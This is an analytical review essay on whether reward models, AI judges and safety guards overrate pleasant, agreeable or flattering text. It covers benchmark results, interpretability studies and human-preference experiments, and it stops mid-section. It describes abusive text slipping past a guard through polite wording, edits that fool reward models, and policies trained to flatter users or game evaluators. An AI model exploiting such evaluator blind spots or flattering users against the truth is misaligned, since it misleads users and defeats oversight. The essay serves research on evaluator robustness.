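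Their own results suggest that the problem persists in newer guards. One guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. The word "unsafe" may well have lowered the score of a harmless sentence, although the missing apology could also have contributed.

In an example of the opposite error, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a demeaning statement about people with intellectual disabilities a safety score of 0.26, but gave 0.87 to a more formal version that presented the same proposal as being for their protection. This looks like politely worded abuse getting past a guard, although the claim about protection also changed the meaning somewhat. Another version in a completely different style scored even higher, so politeness can't be the whole explanation.

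A classifier may miss abuse because the message lacks hostile words or because it contains pleasant ones. A researcher could separate these causes by adding courteous phrases to an abusive message while leaving its hostile words in place. A classifier that relies only on hostile words should still flag the message, but one that treats courtesy as a sign of safety should flag it less often.

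## One weakness or several?

Reward models, judges and guards could share a weakness for pleasant text in three senses. They could share a symptom, so that each scores pleasant text more favourably than it deserves. They could share a cause, such as a bias learned in pretraining, though a shared symptom doesn't imply a shared cause. Or the same text could mislead all of them, which someone would need to get a bad answer past several evaluators at once.

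Reward models and AI judges share a weakness for answers that agree with or flatter the user. It is less clear that they share one for answers that are merely cheerful. There is little evidence of a common cause. Language models represent good and bad along an internal direction, which could plausibly be the cause, but the experiments on it didn't test whether evaluators use it to grade answers.

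The most direct test would give the same pleasant texts to reward models, judges and guards. Two experiments each cover two of the three. Zhou and colleagues gave the same rewritten pairs of answers to 11 judges and seven reward models for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. Yongxi Zhou's team gave the same added passages to judges and guards, but the passages were solemn rather than pleasant.

### The same symptom

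The table gives the bias sensitivity rates from JudgeBiasBench for five features, that is, the share of correct verdicts that each feature turned wrong.

| Feature | Judges: range | Judges: median | Reward models: range | Reward models: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.0–51.4% | 12.3% | 4.7–14.9% | 9.3% |
| Sycophancy | 8.1–50.3% | 27.6% | 10.5–20.5% | 16.6% |
| Confident wording | 5.9–68.4% | 23.3% | 6.3–28.1% | 20.6% |
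| Length | 11.2–73.8% | 36.2% | 12.5–38.2% | 22.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 12.2–61.9% | 35.9% | 20.4–50.2% | 38.4% |

Sentiment had the smallest effect of the five in both families. The judges' range is much wider mainly because it includes GPT-3.5-Turbo and four small models fine-tuned for grading, all of which changed at least 20% of their correct verdicts. The four most accurate judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2-Instruct) changed between 3.0% and 8.3%, close to the rates of the best reward models. These rates represent few changed verdicts (Kimi's 3.0% is about 10 out of 332).

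Sycophancy affected 16 of the 18 evaluators more than sentiment did. The true gap may be larger, because two people who checked a small sample of the rewrites (16 pairs for sycophancy and 12 for sentiment) found that about a fifth of the sycophancy rewrites didn't contain the intended feature, while all the sentiment rewrites did. But the sycophancy category includes both agreement and flattery, so the result doesn't show that praise alone affects evaluators more than cheerfulness does.

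The sentiment figures also don't clearly show a preference for cheerful text. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the wrong answer calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, and the right answer begins with "Regrettably". An evaluator that chose the wrong answer might be favouring the cheerful tone or penalising the regretful one. The earlier CALM experiment suggests that the second possibility matters, since its judges penalised sad answers far more than cheerful ones. If many of the rewrites resemble this example, some of these evaluators may not favour cheerful text at all.

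Noise from rewriting could also account for much of a rate as low as 3% or 5%. Over all 12 biases, Kimi changed 437 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but it also changed 340 of its 884 wrong verdicts to correct ones. One likely reason for the corrections is the Gemini filter, which may have left rewrites that are easier to judge than the originals. Zhou and colleagues pooled the wrong-to-correct changes over all the biases, so we can't subtract the noise from the sentiment figures.

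The reward models also give each answer a numerical score, which provides a second measurement. After the rewrites, the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank in all seven models. It fell by only 7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B but by 45% for GRM-Llama3-8B. Random noise should have widened the gap in some models, so this is better evidence that the features had an effect in the expected direction. These averages again combine sentiment with other features.

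### Are some evaluators weak on everything?

If evaluators have a single weakness for pleasant text, those that are very sensitive to sentiment should also be very sensitive to sycophancy. The 11 judges fit this prediction closely. Ranking them by sensitivity to sentiment and by sensitivity to sycophancy gives a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

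But the judges' sensitivity to sentiment correlates just as strongly with preferences unrelated to pleasantness. Its rank correlation is 0.97 with a preference for needless specific detail, 0.95 with a preference for confident wording and 0.86 with a preference for length. Its correlation with accuracy on the unaltered pairs is −0.89. So the less accurate judges were more easily swayed by almost any change of style, including a more pleasant tone.

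Some of this pattern would appear whatever the rewrite added. JudgeLM-7B chose the better answer only 53.4% of the time, barely above chance, so many of its correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses. If it guesses again after the rewrite, it will get about half of those cases wrong.

The reward models are a useful comparison because their accuracy varied only from 79% to 83%. Among them, the rank correlation between sentiment and sycophancy is only about 0.2. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderately strong relationship, but the result is what we would expect if differences in general ability produced most of the correlation among judges.

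Individual evaluators also have their own weak points, which differences in ability don't fully explain. Qwen3-8B and Selene-1-Mini, a fine-tuned judge of about the same size, were almost equally accurate on the unaltered pairs (75.8% and 75.2%). Yet Selene was about twice as sensitive to sentiment and more than twice as sensitive to confident wording, while Qwen3-8B was three times as sensitive to the order of the answers. Zang and colleagues also found weak points specific to individual reward models.

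### Training against the symptom

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce these biases in both families. They had GPT-4o write extra bad answers for existing preference pairs. Each new answer contained a subtle error and strongly displayed one of the features. For example, a wrong answer might be unusually cheerful or full of citations. GPT-4o then checked that the original good answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material.

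For judges, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a small number of GPT-4o's explanations and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. For reward models, they used a loss that compares the good answer with all the bad ones at once:

loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the score of the good answer, s₋ is the score of the original bad answer, and each sᵢ is the score of an added bad answer. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in score. Suppose the good answer scores 1 and the original bad answer scores 0. If a cheerful wrong answer also scores 1, the fraction in brackets is about 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. If the reward model learns to give the cheerful wrong answer 0, the fraction rises to about 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

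The table compares this "bias-aware" training with training on ordinary preference data.

| Evaluator | Training | Overall bias sensitivity | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | Bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
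| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | Bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The new data mattered more than the new loss. The Qwen reward model's sensitivity was 14.4% with the bias-aware data and an ordinary loss, but 30.4% with the new loss and without the data. Scores on general tests of evaluators were mixed. The Llama reward model rose from 67.3% to 70.1% on RM-Bench, which tests fine distinctions, but fell from 60.6% to 56.6% on JudgeBench.

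After bias-aware training, all three evaluators were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. An evaluator that ignored cheerfulness should be about equally accurate on both. The filter may explain part of the difference. But for style features such as tone, the feature always appears in a bad answer in the extra training examples and in the worse answer in the benchmark. An evaluator could therefore score well by learning a new shortcut, treating cheerfulness as a sign of a bad answer. Researchers could test for this by adding the feature to the better answer and checking whether the evaluator became less likely to choose it.

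The success in both families doesn't show that the biases share a cause, because Zhou and colleagues trained each evaluator separately. They also reported only overall rates for the trained evaluators, so we don't know how much sensitivity to sentiment changed.

### The same cause

JudgeBiasBench allows a rough check on whether reward models have similar biases when they share a pretrained model or when they share preference data. Two of its reward models, both from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, learned from the same preference data, but one started from Qwen3-8B and the other from Llama 3.1 8B. Their sensitivity rates differ by an average of only about 2 percentage points per bias. An older Skywork model also started from Llama 3.1 8B but learned from different data. Its rates differ from those of the newer Llama-based model by an average of about 9 points, and its sensitivity to sentiment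 is 14.9%, compared with 4.7% for the newer model.

Five reward models and one judge in the benchmark derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and their sensitivity to sentiment ranges from 4.7% to 20.6%. This suggests that later training, including the labels, determines how strong the bias is. But the comparison covers very few models, and the new Skywork data may have reduced every bias simply by being larger and cleaner. Pretraining could still create a tendency that good labels suppress.

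In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether different biases move a judge's internal activations in the same direction. They took 4,500 questions with answers and, for each of seven kinds of cue, made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer. For example, the favourable version might include a note that 96% of reviewers rated the answer highly, while the unfavourable version would say 19%. Seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

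Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even though that average leaves out two kinds of favourable cue that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores. One of these, a note that most reviewers liked the answer, reduced that judge's average from 5.84 to 5.38. Unfavourable cues therefore affected the judges' scores much more than favourable ones did. By contrast, the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested on one-word answers distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones.

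Tone had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B in either direction. The study's "positive sentiment" version replaces plain words with neutral, scholarly ones rather than cheerful ones, so that moss and trees become "taxonomically associated" with a forest. It raised the average score to 6.01. The negative version is sarcastic and gloomy, with phrases like "wretched, damp moss", and lowered the average only to 5.77.

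That small penalty is hard to reconcile with the much larger effect of a sad or angry tone in CALM. The CALM judges compared two answers instead of scoring one, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The choice of judges and the strength of the rewrites probably matter too.

To find the direction for each kind of cue, Xu and colleagues selected answers whose score had changed by at least two points and compared the judge's activations with and without the cue. They then added the direction to the activations while the judge read an answer without the cue. If the direction carries the bias, the score should still change. They repeated this with the direction for a different cue and with random directions of the same size.

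The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The numbers are Wasserstein distances, here the average number of points the scores have to move to turn the original set into the new one.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Directions for other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims marked as lacking citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
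| Author belongs to a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Raw AI output that nobody reviewed | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The directions for other cues produce about 40–45% of the effect, which suggests that the four cues partly overlap. The first two columns would match if all four cues worked through exactly the same direction, and the directions for other cues would do no better than random ones if the cues had nothing in common. Xu and colleagues interpret the partial overlap as a shared region of the judge's activations in which each bias has its own direction.

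The overlap is weaker evidence for a common cause than it may appear. The researchers built these directions from answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points, so each direction probably reflects, in part, the general difference between high and low scores. The directions for two unrelated biases would overlap to the extent that both reflect this difference.

Judges from three developers also represented these biases in partly similar ways. Xu and colleagues aligned the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B and compared their directions for three cues. The cosine similarities were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same direction and random directions would average about 0. But they did not include tone in this comparison, the swap test or the other steering tests, and they studied no reward models or guards.

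### An internal direction from bad to good

A common cause would be more plausible if language models had a general internal representation of good and bad that pleasant words could activate. There is quite good evidence for part of this. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values. The direction along which its activations varied most had a correlation of 0.89 with its verdicts.

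Pushing the activations along this direction also changed how the model classified the mood of news headlines. It affected the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Nearly the same direction separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. When the researchers pushed the model towards a false answer, it often invented reasons for that answer. In one case, it put "ice" before "house" and claimed that "i" comes before "h".

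If pleasant wording pushed an evaluator along this direction, the evaluator might judge the answer to be more accurate as well as nicer, so tone could directly cause a wrong grade. However, Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly and didn't test whether cheerful wording has the same effect. Most of the tasks also had a verdict of approval at one end, such as "support", "true" or "positive", so the direction may represent approval more than pleasantness. Any judge has to represent its verdict somehow, so finding that representation isn't evidence of bias.

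More recently, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) connected positive and negative states with choices. The researchers had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They derived a direction from passages describing contentment, distress and other states, then added it to the model's activations while it reread the passages about one of the places. They left the text unchanged and stopped the intervention before asking the model to choose a place. Five of the seven models clearly favoured a place after a positive intervention and avoided it after a negative one.

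In versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at successive stages of training, the effect was almost absent after pretraining and small after the model had learned from example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The direction itself hardly changed. So the model seems to learn to distinguish positive from negative during pretraining, and preference training seems to connect that distinction to its choices.

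This is close to the evidence needed for the shared-flaw view, since reward models also learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and most prompted judges have had preference training. But a model could prefer the more pleasant of two places and still mark a pleasant wrong answer as wrong. Guards learn from safety labels, so they may not form the connection unless they start from a model that already has it.

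A single direction may be too simple an explanation. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on messages that differed only in their news, such as acceptance by or rejection from a PhD programme. One layer at a time, he replaced the activations for a neutral message with those for the good or bad news, and measured how much the model's reply changed. Bad news had its strongest effect 14–27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53–66%. If large models work the same way, separate processing of good and bad signs might help explain why judges penalise bad signs more than they reward good ones. However, Venkatesh measured replies to users, not scores.

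*The Value Axis* (2026) suggests another possible link. It identifies a direction in Qwen3-8B that indicates whether the model is on the right track in a task. Pushing the model along this direction should make encouraging expressions more likely, including the Chinese for "go further" and "bonus points". This shows a connection from success to encouraging words, but a judge that overrated encouraging answers would need the reverse connection, from the words to an impression of success.

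None of these five studies tested whether an evaluator scores answers by a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. The tools for such a test exist, at least for reward models. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software that starts from the way most reward models compute a score:

r = w · h + b

As before, w stands for the weights applied to the final activations. If v is the direction for a concept, adding αv to those activations changes the reward by exactly α(w · v). A large positive w · v would suggest that the reward model rewards the concept.

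The calculation is exact only at the last step. A change made earlier passes through the remaining layers, which can amplify or cancel it. In two reward models based on Llama, Nadaf compared the contribution that the calculation assigns to each component with the change in reward after replacing that component's activations. The rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.03, so the calculation did not predict which components affected the reward. To find that out, researchers would have to change the activations and measure the result.

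The software includes directions for agreement, confidence, formality and hedging, and users can add their own. A good test would add a pleasantness direction while a reward model scores a neutral answer, then remove that direction while it scores a cheerful one. If removing it eliminated the effect of cheerful wording in a reward model, a judge and a guard built on the same pretrained model, that would be strong evidence of a common cause.

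### The same text

Even evaluators with unrelated biases could overrate the same text if it contained something that each was biased towards. The study by Tamber and colleagues shows why it's important to distinguish a method that works on several models from a single text that fools them all. They attacked a retriever, a reranker and a reward model with the same kinds of edit. Given many attempts, misspellings and simple word changes raised a bad text above a good one in more than 93% of cases for every type of model.

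The search adapted its edits to each model, so a single misspelled text might not fool all three. In another attack, the researchers inserted unrelated sentences from the same collection into good texts. This should never raise the score, but it did for 31% of the altered texts with the retriever, 21% with the reranker and only 2% with the reward model.

Defences didn't carry over reliably between attacks, even within a single model. Training a model to resist misspellings often did little against inserted sentences, and for rerankers, stronger training against inserted sentences tended to make misspellings more effective. Reward models were a partial exception, because training them against inserted sentences also cut the success rate of misspellings from 93% to 85%. Combining several kinds of training generally worked best, and for the reward model it cut success rates to 63% for misspellings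 and 0.03% for inserted sentences.

These results give some reason to doubt that a defence against one cue will protect against another, though none of the cues tested was pleasant wording. The best evidence on how different evaluators judge identical texts comes from safety tests, where the same refusal wording misled GPT-4o-mini far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5.

JudgeBiasBench could better show whether evaluators share a weakness for pleasant text, because Zhou and colleagues stored every verdict. Their published rates show how often each evaluator failed, but not whether different evaluators failed on the same pairs. Suppose a judge and a reward model each fail on 10 of 100 cheerful pairs. We would expect them to share about one failure if their failures were unrelated, but they might share seven or eight if cheerful wording caused both to fail in the same way.

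A large overlap could also arise because some pairs are close calls, where any rewrite might change the verdict. Researchers would therefore need to write a neutral version of every pair too, and count only the pairs where the cheerful version changed the verdict and the neutral one didn't.

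## Is a preference for agreeable text a mistake?

Whether a preference for agreeable text is a mistake depends on what the evaluator is meant to do. If it is meant to predict which answer people like, AI judges are making a mistake, because they favour agreeable answers much more often than people do. Reward models favour them about as often as people do, or slightly less. If the evaluator is meant to pick the answer that is true or does the user good, favouring agreement with a mistaken user is an error even when people share the preference.

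The taste view, that evaluators favour pleasant text because people do, therefore fits reward models better than AI judges. It also explains a preference for agreement better than a preference for a cheerful tone, because cheerfulness seems to have little connection with the answers people choose.

### Three standards

Suppose a man skipped his sister's wedding after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether he was right. The chatbot says that he was. This could easily be a reply that he likes but would no longer approve of after thinking it over and hearing his sister's side, and that doesn't leave him better off.

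An evaluator can be held to three different standards: immediate liking, considered judgment, and truth or benefit. A thumbs-up button in a chat window records immediate liking. Paid raters who have time and must explain their choices may come closer to considered judgment, but they can still be wrong about the facts. For a factual question, the third standard is whether the answer is correct.

### People and evaluators on the same pairs

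Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's choices with those of reward models and AI judges on the same answers. In the double rewrites for their 100 opinionated questions, GPT-4o made the agreeable version validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, with instructions not to overdo it. Three crowdworkers from the US or UK compared each pair and gave a reason for their choice. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the pairs, and three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared them.

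Crowdworkers preferred the agreeable version in about half the pairs, while the judges preferred it in roughly 75–85%. If crowdworkers pick the agreeable version in 50 of 100 pairs and a judge picks it in 80, the judge must disagree with them on at least 30. The wording of the task might explain a little of this gap, since the judges had to say which response was "better" and the crowdworkers had to say which one they preferred.

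The reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, or somewhat less often, which was unusual among the features in the study. By contrast, they chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.

Despite the similar averages, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. To see how high that is, suppose that a reward model's choices had nothing to do with people's. The expected rate of disagreement would be

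h(1 − s) + s(1 − h)

where h is the share of pairs in which people choose the agreeable version and s is the share in which the reward model does. When h is 0.5, this comes to 50% whatever the value of s. The reward models therefore did only a little better than they would have done by ignoring what people wanted.

But the crowdworkers hardly agreed with one another either. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1% for the 85 pairs with a clear majority, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. That means 19 votes were unanimous and 66 were split. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, for an average agreement rate of 75%.

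The "human preference" in this test may be mostly noise, which no evaluator could have predicted well. People may not have cared much about mild agreement in answers to someone else's question, or some may have liked it while others disliked it. In either case, much of the 40.6% could come from the votes rather than the reward models. The judges' result is harder to explain this way, because they consistently preferred a version that people as a group did not.

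### Retraining against agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the bias out of the reward models. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer was sycophantic and had GPT-4o add agreement to the answer the original label had rejected. They trained the reward models on 500 of these pairs, in which the agreeable answer was always the worse one.

After retraining, the reward models chose the agreeable version less often, by 7.9 percentage points, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the reward models had already chosen the agreeable version less often than people did. Disagreement would rise by about this much if, for example, retraining made a reward model switch away from the agreeable version in eight of 100 pairs, and people had preferred that version in six of the eight.

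The explanation is plausible, and the taste view predicts the same result, but the rise may be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11.0 points to a rise of 18.7, and the interval for the drop in agreeable choices also includes zero. The same method clearly worked for vague answers, which people disliked but the reward models favored. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 points, with an interval that excludes zero. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed for any of the features.

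None of this shows whether the retrained reward models were better or worse at judging truth. The questions were about opinions, so most had no correct answer to check against.

### Agreement with false beliefs

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, suggested in 2021 that training on human judgments might produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. Sharma and colleagues later gave the first full account of how human preferences could reward sycophancy over truth. They looked for this effect in the preference data, in people's choices and in the preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

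The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dataset that Revel and colleagues also studied. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression predicted people's choices from these comparisons. The regression was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

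Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. But no single feature changed the probability that people would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. People therefore favored both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

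To test that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model rated a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. However, the corrections gave no explanation, while the sycophantic answers included long arguments. Each sycophantic answer was also the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another preference model. The result may therefore show a preference for a well-argued answer over a curt one.

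The comparison with corrections that explained the mistake is fairer. The preference model usually chose these over the sycophantic answers, but it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though they too did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

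As far as the researchers knew, the crowdworkers didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. The sycophantic answer flattered somebody else, so a crowdworker who chose it probably did so because it was convincing. That choice reflects a lack of knowledge more than a taste for agreement. It is an error by the standard of considered judgment as well as truth, because a crowdworker who learned the facts would presumably choose differently.

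The preference model could also apply a stricter standard when prompted. Sharma and colleagues prefaced the conversation with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to provide them. The preference model then chose less sycophantic answers from the candidates.

### What preference data since then adds

Sharma and colleagues' regression did not distinguish between agreeing with users who were right and agreeing with users who were wrong. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made that distinction in hh-rlhf and two other datasets. They had Gemini 3 Flash classify each claim a user made, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and rate each answer from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation).

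The table shows how much people's choices favoured the more agreeable answer. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
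| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These aren't matched pairs, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways, especially when the user was right.

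In hh-rlhf and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement more when the user had a fact right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Preferring agreement with a user who is right is not a mistake by any of the three standards. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters there favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. These voters rate chatbots they are using themselves, so they may have been defending their own views. This would fit Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that the preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

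The stakes for the user also made no consistent difference. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin in favor of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in hh-rlhf. If people prefer agreement, the strength of that preference depends heavily on who they are and what a study asks them to do.

Positive tone has an even weaker connection with people's choices. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured the sentiment of chosen and rejected texts in hh-rlhf. The correlation between positive sentiment and being chosen was about 0.017, so the chosen texts were only about 0.03 standard deviations more positive. The correlation for politeness markers was −0.007. Joy was the most common tone in both groups. The chosen texts had slightly more joy and love, and the rejected texts had slightly more anger.

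The true connection is probably somewhat stronger than this. The texts averaged about 950 characters, which suggests that Oprea and Bâra measured whole conversations rather than just the final replies. The two conversations in an hh-rlhf pair are often identical up to the last reply, and the shared text would hide a difference in tone. Comparing only the two final replies would be a more sensitive test.

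Even so, the result counts against the view that reward models favor positive tone because people do. Revel and colleagues studied a reward model trained on this dataset and found that sentiment was among the features that most affected the reward. If people's choices in the same data barely depended on tone, the model probably wasn't just copying human taste.

### Whether users like it and whether it helps them

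Most raters in these datasets judge an answer only once. Three recent sets of experiments instead had people talk to assistants that differed in how readily they agreed, and measured both what people thought of the assistants and what happened afterwards.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its responses 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint with the same title, which covers two of the experiments.

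They were also 1.03 points more convinced that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody else judged their conflicts, so some of them may really have been in the right. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had decided that the person was in the wrong. The effects were larger in those experiments, which is stronger evidence of distorted judgment, but the conflicts were imagined.

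One of these experiments also varied the style of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm therefore seems to come from agreement rather than a friendly tone, so an evaluator that marked down warmth would be penalising the wrong feature.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also separated agreement from tone in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by giving all their assistants the same style instructions. They let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants and choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely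 than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, participants consistently found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. The gains didn't extend much beyond the conversations. The sycophantic assistant had no measurable effect on participants' emotional well-being or on how well they felt other people understood them. Their satisfaction with real social interactions was slightly lower, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 with the neutral assistant. This effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. They had also chosen topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

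People may not want more flattery than they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with its default behaviour. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%.

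In policy discussions with 200 people, the objective version got the lowest ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, and people also found it less respectful. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the default. An evaluator that always gave higher scores for more agreement would therefore be wrong even about what people like.

We can't tell from this study whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the objective version expressed it. The participants also never saw the factual questions that the objective version did well on, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback. The quality of the final emails, as graded by another AI model, didn't differ significantly among the four versions of the assistant.

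Considered judgment is the standard with the least evidence. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people who described what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. This suggests that many people would, on reflection, reject a pleasant falsehood. But a survey response isn't a considered judgment of a particular answer, and the user studies didn't show people that a reply was wrong and then ask them to rate it again. Experience alone doesn't seem to change the preference, since participants in the three-week trial still rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful at the end.

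### Which results count as errors

The table applies the three standards to the main results about agreement. Some of the entries are judgment calls, especially in the middle column.

| Result | Immediate liking | Considered judgment | Truth or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges chose the agreeable answer far more often than people did | Error | Unknown | Mostly doesn't apply, because the questions asked for opinions |
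| Their reward models chose it about as often as people, but in different pairs | Partly error, partly noise in the votes | Unknown | Mostly doesn't apply |
| Sharma and colleagues' preference model often chose a false answer over an explained correction | Error only where people chose the correction | Error | Error |
| Fein and colleagues' reward models switched to a mistaken user's answer | Unknown, because nobody asked people | Very probably an error | Error |
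| An evaluator copies users' high ratings of a chatbot that affirms them in a conflict | Correct | Unknown | Probably an error, if the user was in the wrong |

A reward model trained on votes like those in Chatbot Arena will probably score agreement with some invalid moral claims above disagreement, because the voters preferred agreement. Predicting the votes more accurately wouldn't fix this. A developer would need different labels, for example from raters who can check the facts.

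The taste view is a much weaker defence of judges. Researchers who ask a judge which answer is better are usually asking about quality, and the judges Bharadwaj and colleagues tested didn't match people's preferences either.

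## What a model trained against these evaluators learns

A model trained against an evaluator that slightly favours pleasant text can learn to write much more of it, because training increases whatever raises the score. Researchers and companies have seen this with cheerful goodbyes, self-praise and, in ChatGPT in April 2025, flattery. Much of what these models learned looks like a stylistic habit, though a model can also learn to change its behaviour depending on the reader. The evidence for a general aim of pleasing the evaluator comes from models that researchers built to have that aim.

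### How a small bonus grows

A policy trained only to maximise reward may drift into text that scores well but makes no sense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the starting model and π is the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

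π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose an evaluator adds δ points to the reward for flattering answers, and their rewards are otherwise distributed like those of other answers. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(δ/β). If 5% of the starting model's answers are flattering, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. The odds rise to 0.39, so about 28% of the trained model's answers are flattering.

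Flattery may also make an answer worse, for instance by replacing a needed correction. If the evaluator deducts c points for this, the multiplier becomes exp((δ − c)/β). The table gives the share of flattering answers after training, for a starting share of 5% and a bonus of 1 point.

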